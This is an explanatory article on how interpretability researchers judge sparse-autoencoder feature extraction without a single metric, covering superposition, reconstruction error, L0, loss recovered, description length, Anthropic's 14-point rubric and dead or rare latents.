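# How researchers judge feature-extraction methods in interpretability without a single quantitative standard

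## What feature extraction produces and what a measure of success would need

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Feature-extraction methods rewrite each list as a combination of simpler components, which researchers hope people can understand one at a time. One component might indicate that the text is in Arabic script, for example, and another that it is a DNA sequence. Since 2023, the main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first.

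An SAE returns thousands of components, and whoever trained it must then decide whether they are any good. Researchers have no agreed metric for this, partly because of the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Single neurons are the obvious components to study, each being one position in the list of activations, but they are usually hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a very small language model, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to one thing monosemantic. *Transcoders Beat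 Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) treats it as widely recognised that most neurons are polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent four times out of five, it kept four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

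Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and the network can remove it by subtracting a small constant and setting anything negative to zero. Two features active at once cause more trouble. If they are not neighbours, their sum points exactly along the direction of the feature between them, at strength 0.62, so the two numbers are the same whether both features are active or only the one between them is weakly active. The arrangement is useful only when features are rarely active together, which is why sparsity matters so much.

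Larger networks have far more room for features. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that, in the same kind of toy network, feature directions can all stay perpendicular as long as the network represents no more features than it has dimensions. If it represents more, some directions must overlap, and the network may still leave out other features.

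It is less certain how far this carries over to real language models, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what one should generalise from their toy models. The usefulness of SAEs does not depend entirely on the answer. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable breakdown of the activations would be worth having even if the network did some of its computation differently.

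### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition suggests looking for many more directions than there are neurons, with only a few active on any one token. An SAE has both assumptions built in. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 units for a layer of 512 neurons.

Take the activations of the layer on one token, a vector *x* of 512 numbers. The encoder turns it into 4,096 numbers:

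*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

The matrix *E* has one row for each unit, and each row is a pattern that the encoder compares with *x*. The vectors *b* and *c* are constant offsets. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, so a unit whose pattern matches poorly stays silent. These units are the latents, and the numbers in *f* are their activity. (The papers of 2023 call the latents "features" too, which blurs a distinction worth keeping, since a latent may or may not match anything the network itself represents.) The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

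*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

The matrix *D* has one column for each latent, and each column is a direction in the space of neurons. Each active latent adds its direction, scaled by its activity. Together, the columns form the dictionary.

Nobody tells the SAE what any latent should mean. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make one quantity as small as possible, on average over a great many tokens:

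loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The squared distance between original and copy rewards accurate reconstruction. The sum penalizes latent activity, and the experimenter chooses λ (lambda) to set the strength of this penalty. The penalty is essential because recovering 4,096 numbers from 512 generally has infinitely many solutions, and it becomes feasible only on the assumption that nearly all of the 4,096 are zero. An SAE could halve the penalty without changing the copy by halving every activity and doubling the length of every column of *D*, so Bricken and colleagues fix each column at length 1. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) still defines a standard SAE by this formula.

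The sum of activities stands in for the number of active latents, which researchers want to keep low. The count itself changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The two measures can differ a lot, since one latent at strength 10 adds as much to the sum as ten latents at strength 1. Penalising strength also distorts the result by making latents too weak, an effect called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a single latent that should have the value 1, at λ = 1. Training minimises (1 − *f*)² + *f*, which is lowest at *f* = ½, so the latent has half its proper strength even though *f* = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction.

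### Reconstruction error, L0 and loss recovered

Nearly every paper on SAEs reports three measurements. Reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones, usually measured as mean squared error (MSE). Some papers, including *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), report the fraction of variance explained instead. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. The training loss can only approximate this count.

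Loss recovered asks how much the errors matter to the language model. A small error in the wrong direction could ruin its predictions, and a large one could be harmless. The measurement uses the language model's own loss, which is a different quantity from the SAE's training loss and rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. Researchers run the model normally, then with the component under study set to zero, then with the SAE's copy in place of the real activations. Suppose the three losses are 3.00, 4.00 and 3.21. Removing the component costs 1.00, and substituting the copy costs 0.21. The copy has therefore preserved 0.79 of what the component contributes:

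(4.00 − 3.21) / (4.00 − 3.00) = 79%

An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% on this scale, and a perfect copy scores 100%. Bricken and colleagues also report 79% for their main dictionary. They warn that this figure overstates the dictionary's quality, because a model with a whole layer zeroed may be an especially bad baseline. If a less disruptive way of removing the component gave a loss of 3.50 instead of 4.00, the same copy would score 58% rather than 79%.

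Sparsity and accuracy pull against each other, since allowing more latents to fire generally makes for a better copy. When one SAE beats another on both counts the choice is easy. When each wins on one, somebody has to decide how much accuracy a given amount of sparsity is worth, and the training loss looks like the natural place to find the answer, because it already adds the two together. But the answer it gives is the one the experimenter put in. Consider two finished dictionaries:

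| | Reconstruction error | Sum of activities | Loss at λ = 0.005 | Loss at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run P | 0.10 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Run Q | 0.05 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.25 |

At λ = 0.005 Q scores better, and at λ = 0.02 P does. The order flips at 0.01, although neither dictionary has changed, and nothing about the language model determines which λ is correct. Published values of λ are not on a common scale, because they depend on how each team normalises the activations. Bricken and colleagues used 0.004 for one of their runs, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used 5 in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

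In that last project, which took SAEs to Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, the training loss was of some use. With λ held at 5, dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable latents and a better L0, so the researchers used the loss to decide how many latents to train and for how long. They also wrote that they had little confidence the measure was optimal and that another λ might work better. The training loss can therefore help researchers choose between runs of a single training recipe, but it can't establish which recipe is best.

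### Three conditions for a good decomposition

Bricken and colleagues set out what they wanted from a dictionary before they measured anything. People should be able to describe when each feature is active, and that description should stay accurate on varied text, including text written to prove it wrong. People should also be able to describe how each feature affects the later stages of the model, and those effects should be consistent with when it is active. For example, a feature that fires on Arabic script should make Arabic characters more likely to come next. Together, the features should explain a significant part of what the layer does, as measured by the model's loss.

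Loss recovered measures only the last of these, so a trivial dictionary can score perfectly on it and fail the others. If the SAE has 512 latents and each one copies a different neuron, the reconstruction error is zero, because the layer's activations are never negative and ReLU leaves them unchanged. Loss recovered is then 100%, but the latents are the same polysemantic neurons that researchers were trying to get away from. A dictionary whose only latent is for Arabic script fails the opposite way, because the latent's cause and effect are perfectly clear but it accounts for almost nothing.

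Measuring L0 as well would catch the copied neurons if many of them fire at once, but sparse neurons are not necessarily readable either. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model must split its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69, so the model predicts better with a polysemantic neuron. This argument does not transfer directly to an SAE, which trains on squared error rather than prediction, but it does show that a low count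 of active units is not proof that each one represents only one thing.

In practice, too, better scores on sparsity and reconstruction have not always come with more interpretable latents. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a team trying to reduce shrinkage replaced the usual penalty on activity with one that levels off for strongly active latents (a tanh function). The new SAEs improved on both L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret, and some were active on more than 10% of tokens. The team dropped the idea. A later Anthropic update reported that other designs that reduce shrinkage also produced frequently active latents, but that these turned out to be interpretable in large, very sparse dictionaries. The tanh result therefore "may not have been as pathological as previously thought". Both assessments depended on examining what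 the latents responded to, which L0 and loss recovered do not measure.

A direct measure of success would compare the dictionary with the features the network actually has. This is easy in a toy network, because the experimenter put the features there. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network with 22 well-represented features and counted how many of them had a closely matching direction in the dictionary. No list of the true features exists for a language model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason evaluating SAEs is harder than most evaluation in machine learning.

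Researchers have not settled what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, "a property humans understand", would exclude features that people don't understand. They used the third as a working definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they concede that it is slightly circular. Some features may also not fit in a dictionary that represents each feature as a single direction. Anthropic's later update discusses work showing that two language models represent the days of the week as positions around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

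Interpretability is also hard to measure because it depends on what the reader knows and how long they look. Bricken and colleagues several times found latents that made no sense at first but became clear on closer inspection. The reader's limits can also make a correct dictionary look bad. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-folding system. If it had learned an important chemical structure that no chemist yet understood, a latent that captured the structure perfectly would look like noise and fail a test of readability.

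Researchers are left with proxy metrics, measurable quantities that stand in for the quality they care about. In 2023, Anthropic's team used several together, including manual inspection and reconstruction error. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers now commonly consider reconstruction error, L0 and loss recovered necessary but insufficient. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, observes that many researchers still optimise the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy despite the known limitations.

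Chanin lists criteria for a good proxy. It should rise with true quality wherever true quality is known, and it should improve as an SAE trains. Repeating the measurement on the same SAE should give the same score. Differences between SAEs should be larger than the noise in the score, and the ranking should not depend on settings that are supposed to be interchangeable. Researchers can check most of these criteria on an ordinary language model, but they can check agreement with true quality only on an artificial model, because only an artificial model has features that are known in advance.

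## Anthropic's one-layer model, 2023: four signals in place of one score

Bricken and colleagues tried to meet their three conditions on a very simple language model, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with a single layer. That layer had an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a set of 512 neurons that processes each token separately. The team trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then ran it on 40 million passages, recorded the neurons' activity on 250 tokens from each, and trained SAEs on about 8 billion of these recordings. The SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the main one had 4,096.

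A model this small probably represents fewer features than a large one, so a small dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover most of them. The researchers could therefore train many dictionaries and compare them. The MLP is also the last step before the output, so each latent has a nearly linear effect on the model's scores for the next token. This lets a researcher read off which tokens a latent makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues warn that this convenience makes it less certain that their results hold for models with more layers.

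Bricken and colleagues still had to decide whether a given dictionary was good. People who train machine-learning models usually follow the test loss, the model's error on data held back from training. The researchers write that they spent quite some time looking for an equivalent and "have yet to find anything satisfactory". Test loss works well for a language model because it measures the task itself, predicting text. An SAE's loss measures how accurately it copies its input and how sparse its latents are, but the researchers wanted those properties only as a means of getting latents they could understand.

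### Total information, the first candidate

Anthropic's researchers first tried a metric from data compression. If a dictionary captures the real structure of the activations, anyone who has it can describe an activation vector briefly by naming a few latents and their strengths. A dictionary that is too small makes these descriptions long or inaccurate, while one that is too large takes up a lot of space itself. The best dictionary would minimize the combined length of the dictionary and the descriptions.

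Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* had set out the idea a few months earlier, proposing to define features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". This definition would settle both what a feature is and how many latents to train. To measure the information, the team sorted the entries of each matrix into 100 bins and summed how improbable each entry was, so very common values such as zero added little to the total. The method worked on synthetic data made by projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. Dictionaries with the true number of features gave the best combinations of low error and low information, and the curves "bounced" at that size. The team wrote that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find.

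Total information failed as a metric on the one-layer model because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were. A run with hundreds of latents active on each token and a low reconstruction error could score better than a much sparser run with a higher error.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two SAEs each have 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, so that their dictionaries take up about the same space and we can ignore them. One uses exactly 20 latents on every token and the other exactly 100, and each strength takes 8 bits. To describe a token we have to say which latents are active, out of all the possible sets of that size, and how strong each one is:

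| Bits per token | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the active latents | 179 | 673 |
| Giving their strengths | 160 | 800 |
| Total | 339 | 1,473 |

The denser code is 1,134 bits longer, but a complete description also has to include the reconstruction error, which is 512 more numbers. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for every neuron, and we round them all to the same small step. Halving the typical error then saves one bit per neuron, or 512 bits in all, so making up the 1,134 bits takes 1,134 / 512 ≈ 2.2 halvings. The denser SAE, with 100 active latents, therefore has the shorter total description if its root-mean-square error is more than about 4.6 times smaller than the sparser SAE's.

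This sum doesn't measure whether a person could make sense of 100 latents at once. The break-even point also depends on how precisely we record the strengths. If we use 4 bits for each instead of 8, an error 3 times smaller is enough to break even. Synthetic data may have hidden the problem because it contained only sparse features. If real activations also contain structure that a sparse dictionary misses, an SAE can reduce the sum by using many more latents to copy that structure.

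### Holding the error fixed

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, returned to the idea with a change that removes this trade. They first choose the largest error they will tolerate, then train a set of SAEs that all stay within it, and pick the one with the shortest description. A dense SAE gets no credit for being more accurate than required. For a dictionary of *D* latents with *B* bits for each strength, they give an upper bound on the bits per token:

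description length ≲ L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

In the example above, the formula gives 400 and 2,000 bits, a little more than the exact counts because it also counts bits for the order in which we name the latents, which carries no information. The sparsest dictionary doesn't always use the fewest bits, because an SAE usually needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error with fewer active latents, and each latent then takes more bits to name.

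Their illustration with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, is less convincing than the principle. An SAE with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token. The 768 raw activations need 5,376 bits at the same 7-bit precision. Ayonrinde and colleagues say the third option, a dictionary with one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens, needs 13,993 bits. But their own formula gives about 2,006, since naming one passage takes 128 × 15.6 bits.

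The SAE still gives the shortest description of the three, but its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two are exact. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair, though it may be very unfair. If we treat the errors as in the earlier example, sending the missing 7% at the precision of the raw activations takes about 3,900 more bits. That brings the SAE to roughly 5,300 bits, only slightly fewer than the raw activations and well above the dictionary of memorised passages. The formula doesn't count the bits needed to store the dictionary itself, and a dictionary of memorised passages would be impossibly large.

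Their experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, does compare SAEs of different widths and sparsities trained to the same test error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments or blurry patterns, while very wide and sparse ones learned something close to whole digits copied from the data. The shortest description fell in between, where the latents were pen strokes that several digits could share. They note that this minimum is a bounce outside synthetic data, which Anthropic had hoped to see. However, handwritten digits are very different from a language model's activations, and the evidence that strokes are the better answer is that they look sensible to a person.

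Description length also helps researchers judge feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently, so that 1% of tokens have both. One SAE has a latent for each property, and another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. Their reconstructions can be identical, but L0 is 0.20 for the first and 0.19 for the second, and Ayonrinde and colleagues prove that splitting lowers L0 in every such case. The first SAE is better by description length, at 0.938 bits against 0.954. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the first still needs 0.938 bits but the second needs only 0.685, so a separate latent for the combination is now worthwhile. L0 is lower for the second SAE in both cases, so L0 alone can't show when splitting is worthwhile.

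A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity: a person must be able to understand each latent by itself, and the explanation of several latents together must be the sum of their separate explanations. They also acknowledge that training a whole set of SAEs to choose one is expensive. Two years after their proposal, Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, still described "weak consensus about which benchmarks to use".

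### What replaced it

After discarding total information as a measure, Bricken and colleagues relied on four signals: manual inspection, feature density, reconstruction loss and toy models. They gave no formula for weighing these signals against one another.

Reconstruction loss took the least extra work to measure, because it is already part of what the SAE minimises during training. The team wanted to explain what the MLP does, so a reconstruction that differed greatly from the real activations would have led them to explain the wrong thing. Feature density, the fraction of tokens on which each latent fires, requires only counting over a large sample of text. The team found it an "extremely useful guide" when trying out changes to the training method, though they did not fully understand the patterns in it.

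Toy models gave Bricken and colleagues a known right answer to check against, and they call these models crucial to their early progress. An SAE that fails to recover features from data made out of those features is unlikely to do better on a language model. Success on a toy model is weaker evidence. The total information metric, for example, had worked on synthetic data but failed on real data.

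Manual inspection was the slowest of the four signals and the one Anthropic's researchers trusted most. They write that they had no "metric we trust more than human judgment of interpretability", and they had discarded total information as a metric partly because it disagreed with their own impressions of the latents. But they describe measuring interpretability as difficult and slow, so they usually looked at the quicker metrics for everyday decisions, such as how strong to make the sparsity penalty. To test their main claim, that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, they had a person score both.

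### Why the strongest examples mislead

The usual way to interpret a neuron is to find the passages in a large body of text that activate it most and see what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this method can be badly misleading. BERT is a language model from Google that represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The questions from the website Quora that most activated one of these, neuron 221, were about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection alone suggested a clear meaning, but the three meanings were unrelated.

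To find out how common this was, two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

The result for random directions is the most worrying for anyone judging a dictionary. A direction picked at random has no special meaning in the model, yet its strongest examples looked just as meaningful as a neuron's. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places sentences with similar content close together, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours, which tend to share a topic. A different dataset occupies a different region, so other sentences lie furthest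 out in the same direction. A dictionary of arbitrary directions could therefore look very interpretable to someone who read only the top ten examples for each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. Bricken and colleagues worried about a related mistake, which they recognised in their own earlier work. A neuron can seem to have one meaning when it is strongly active but turn out to have several when it is weakly active. They therefore divided the range between zero and a unit's highest activity into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them, so that weak and moderate activity counted as much as the strongest. This does not replace testing on several datasets, because all the examples came from the Pile, which is varied but is still one dataset.

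How specific the latent for Arabic script appears depends on the range of activity examined. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. When the latent's activity is above 5, the figure is 98%, and someone looking only at that range would call it a nearly perfect detector. When it is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script. That is still nearly 200 times the base rate, so even weak activity carries information about Arabic.

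Whether weak activity matters depends on what people want to do with a latent. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activity deserves the most attention because it has the largest effect on the model's predictions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, which discusses the later dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, considers a latent for code errors. Someone who shut the model down whenever that latent fired would get many false alarms, because it also fires on things that are not code errors. Raising the threshold for a shutdown would avoid some false alarms but miss some real errors. The commentary also suggests showing what fraction of a latent's activity falls in each interval, since intervals of equal width can contain very different numbers of tokens.

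Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations of neuron explanations typically still used only the examples that activated a neuron most strongly, and were also noisy and costly.

### The 14-point rubric

For the human test, Bricken and colleagues wrote a six-step scoring guide. The annotator saw examples from across the unit's range of activity and the tokens it makes more likely to come next.

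| Step | What the annotator did | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formed an interpretation from the examples in all intervals and the tokens made more likely | none |
| 2 | Rated his confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| 3 | Rated how well the highlighted, highly active tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| 4 | Rated how well the tokens made more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| 5 | If some of those tokens did not fit, judged whether their effects were clearly separated in size from those of the tokens that did | 0 or 1 |
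| 6 | Rated how specific the interpretation was | 0–3 |

The points add up to 15, but the maximum score is 14, because a latent that earns all 3 points in step 4 cannot earn the point in step 5. A latent with 2 points in step 4 and 1 in step 5 gets the same combined score for those steps as a latent with 3 in step 4, so a total of 14 does not guarantee that all the tokens a latent promotes make sense.

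The steps follow the first two conditions for a good dictionary fairly closely. Step 3 concerns when the latent is active, and step 4 concerns its effect on the model. Specificity matters because a vague interpretation, such as "English text", would fit nearly any example. Confidence describes the annotator's state of mind more than it describes the latent.

Adam Jermyn, a co-author who had helped write the rubric, did all the scoring. He scored blind, which should have prevented him from knowingly favouring latents over neurons. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, about 2.5 for each, and rated each interval separately on how well it agreed with the interpretation of the whole latent or neuron.

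The median interval for a latent scored 12. The researchers considered a latent quite interpretable above 8, a threshold they call very subjective. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about what it represented. The interpretations fit intervals of strong activity better than intervals of weaker activity. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents may point in a slightly different direction from the feature they should match, which would produce a mismatch mainly at low activity.

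One person's taste is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale, especially since a separate test with a language model as the judge also favoured the latents. The exact figure of 12 is much less certain. There was only one annotator, so it is impossible to tell how much a second would have disagreed, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues used two, who disagreed on 8% of the sets for neurons. Blinding is also less effective when the annotator knows the research well, since he may recognise the jumbled examples typical of a neuron. And he rated each interpretation against the same kinds of evidence he had used to form it, so the score indicates how well the interpretation fits that evidence, not whether it would have predicted anything new.

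The sample was also small. Even if all 162 units had been latents, they would have made up about 4% of the dictionary. Before scoring, the team also set aside 460 latents that fired almost never or not at all. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher the team invited to comment, trained his own SAE on another one-layer model and reported that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. His result supports the general finding, but he did not rescore the same latents on the same scale.

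Adding up the steps also hides which criteria a latent met. A latent with full marks for confidence, active tokens and specificity, but none for its effect on the output, scores 11. So does one with 2 for confidence, 3 for active tokens, and full marks for effect and specificity. The first has a very clear trigger but no intelligible effect, so it fails one of the team's own conditions despite scoring well above 8. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues more generally that researchers use "monosemantic" for several related but distinct properties. A unit may respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist being split into smaller parts, and it may have some of these properties without the others.

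### Checking single latents against a rule

For a few latents, Bricken and colleagues could replace the annotator's judgement with a rule. Arabic and Hebrew characters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. DNA sequences consist of the letters A, T, C and G, and base64, a way of writing computer data as text, uses a fixed set of 64 characters. They used these facts to calculate how much more likely a piece of text would be in each context than in the dataset as a whole, and compared the result with the latent's activity.

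On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the correlation between each latent and its rule was 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. These figures may not rank the latents reliably. The researchers think the low figure for base64 is mostly due to the rule, which also picks out hexadecimal strings. Those strings use only 16 characters, and another latent in the dictionary handles them. The DNA latent also often disagreed with its rule. In all but two of the cases the researchers examined, the latent was correct, because the text was DNA but contained something the rule did not allow, such as a space between groups of letters.

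The numbers were precise, but someone still had to read the examples to find out what they meant, including when a latent missed something. For example, the Arabic latent does not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the". A second latent for Arabic script fires in exactly those places, so the misses are not the failure they appear to be.

The team also tested what latents do by changing their values. When they removed the Arabic latent's contribution to the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they fixed the latent at its highest observed value, the model continued a list of numbers with text in Arabic script. These tests are valuable because the SAE isn't trained on the model's output, so its training doesn't force a latent's effects to match the text on which it fires. As a control, the team examined latents from a copy of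 the model with shuffled weights. Apart from latents that stood for single tokens, they could not interpret most of these.

Such thorough checks are possible only for contexts that a simple rule can define. Bricken and colleagues say they chose these latents because they were easy to analyse. Nobody has a comparable rule for text about fantasy games, which a latent might also represent.

### How much of the layer the dictionary explains

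A dictionary could pass all these tests and still leave out most of what the layer does. The researchers say the question they were least able to answer was how much of the layer their dictionary explained. Their partial answer was loss recovered, which was 79% for the main dictionary. It rose to 94.5% for a dictionary with 32 times as many latents (131,072) and the same sparsity penalty, reducing the unexplained share from 21% to 5.5%.

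"Towards Monosemanticity" warns that the fraction of the loss recovered is a misleading unit, because there is probably a long tail of rare features that each contribute very little. The last few percent may therefore require far more latents than all the rest. The recovered 79% also includes latents that nobody can interpret and weak activity that may have several meanings, so it is not the share of the layer that people understand. The paper argues that the figure still seems to measure something real, because removing individual latents, such as the one for Arabic script, harms the model's predictions in the expected way.

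In an appendix, the researchers also report informal experiments in which they reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer from scratch with a small MLP. A few neurons can evidently achieve much of the loss reduction that the 512 achieve, and those neurons need not be interpretable. A low percentage is therefore good evidence against a dictionary, but a high one is only weak evidence for it.

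For a better measure, researchers could write an explanation for each latent, have a language model predict the latent's activity from it, put the predicted values into the network and measure how the loss changes. Unlike the 79% figure, this measure would not count unexplained activity. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a naive version for 100,000 latents would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices for one passage of 4,096 tokens, and a proper test would need many passages.

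Loss recovered also does not show whether the larger dictionary is better. The SAE had one latent for base64 at a dictionary size of 512, three at 4,096, and many more at 16,384. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Some of this splitting may be an artefact of the sparsity penalty, which favours one narrow latent over a combination of two general ones. But the researchers believe many of the splits are real, because the narrower latents also affect the output differently. A general latent for "the" in mathematical writing makes words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely to follow, while a narrower one for "the" in writing about machine learning favours "dataset" and "classifier".

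## How often latents fire: dead, rare and dense latents

The feature density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, so the densities of all the latents in a dictionary add up to L0. If a dictionary of 4,096 latents has an L0 of 20, each latent might fire on about 0.5% of tokens, or 40 of them could each fire on half of all tokens while the other 4,056 never fire. L0 is the same in both cases, even though the second dictionary is clearly defective.

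### Reading a density histogram

In the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, latents typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. These densities would be crowded near zero on a linear scale, so the researchers plot the histogram on a logarithmic one, where each step to the left divides the density by ten. Dead latents, which fire on no token in the sample, have to be counted separately because a logarithmic scale can't show a density of zero.

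The team used each histogram to check how many latents they had recovered and how rare the rarest were. They assumed that a language model has both common and rare features, and that the rare ones are harder for an SAE to learn because they appear in fewer training examples. Larger dictionaries kept yielding more latents and rarer ones, which suggested that the team had not found all the features of even this small model.

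Of the 4,096 latents in the main dictionary, 168 were dead in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team set aside these 460 latents, 11% of the dictionary, before the human scoring. The problem would not have shown up in L0, because the rare latents add less than 0.0003 to that average.

Another run produced a histogram of firing frequencies with two peaks, one near 10⁻⁷ and one near 10⁻⁵. The researchers call the lower group the ultralow density cluster and the upper group the high density cluster, though a latent at the upper peak fires on only about one token in 100,000. They report informally that almost all the latents in the high density cluster were interpretable, and almost none in the ultralow density cluster were.

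The sample size limits what researchers can see at the left end of the histogram. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁶ fires about 8,000 times in the 8 billion activations used for training but only about 100 times in a sample of 100 million, which is enough to estimate its density to within about 10%. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁹ fires about eight times in training and has a 90% chance of never firing in the sample, in which case it looks dead. These figures assume that firings are independent, but rare features often come in bursts, for example when a document contains a long DNA sequence. If the sample takes ten tokens from each passage, as the one behind Anthropic's visualisations did, 100 firings could come from as few as ten passages.

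### Rare features and broken latents

A latent can be rare because it represents something rare. A latent worth keeping might fire only once in ten million tokens, for example on text in an obscure programming language, and a fixed density cutoff would discard it. The two clusters also often overlapped when the dictionary was large and the sparsity penalty strong. Bricken and colleagues therefore added two numbers they could read directly from the SAE's weights.

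In some runs, density alone was not enough to separate the high density cluster of latents, but the cluster separated clearly when the researchers plotted density together with two other quantities. The first is the latent's bias, its constant offset in the encoder. A latent with a strongly negative bias fires only on a very close match to its pattern. The second is the dot product of the latent's encoder and decoder vectors. If the latent adds to the reconstruction what its encoder detects, the two vectors should point in roughly the same direction and their dot product should be clearly positive. A value near zero means that the latent adds something largely unrelated to what made it fire.

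In his replication of Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found no dead latents in his SAE, but more than half of the latents formed an ultra-rare cluster. Nearly all the latents in this cluster had the same encoder direction but different decoder directions, and 95% of the cluster fired at once on one input. Thousands of rare features would not normally fire together on a single token, so the cluster looks much more like one detector copied many times. Because the copies' decoder directions differ, few of them can match the shared encoder direction, which fits Anthropic's use of the dot product between the two.

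Nanda set the cut-off for "ultra-rare" latents at a firing frequency of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than Anthropic's. By his cut-off, the latents in Anthropic's peak at 10⁻⁵ would count as ultra-rare, though Anthropic found almost all of them interpretable. Researchers therefore can't simply apply a cut-off chosen for one SAE to another.

The two accounts also disagree about where the cluster comes from. Anthropic's team thought it was an artefact of training the SAE. Nanda found the same shared direction when he trained from different random starting points, and took this as a sign that the direction was a real property of the language model. But when he forced an SAE to stay perpendicular to that direction, the cluster formed again around a new direction. Both accounts may be partly right, since the model's activations could determine the cluster's direction while SAE training produces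 a cluster in any case. Nanda could not work out what the shared direction meant.

### Bringing dead latents back

A dead latent usually stays dead. Its output is zero on every input, and small changes to its weights leave it at zero, so there is no gradient for improving it. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling, or giving dead latents new weights during training.

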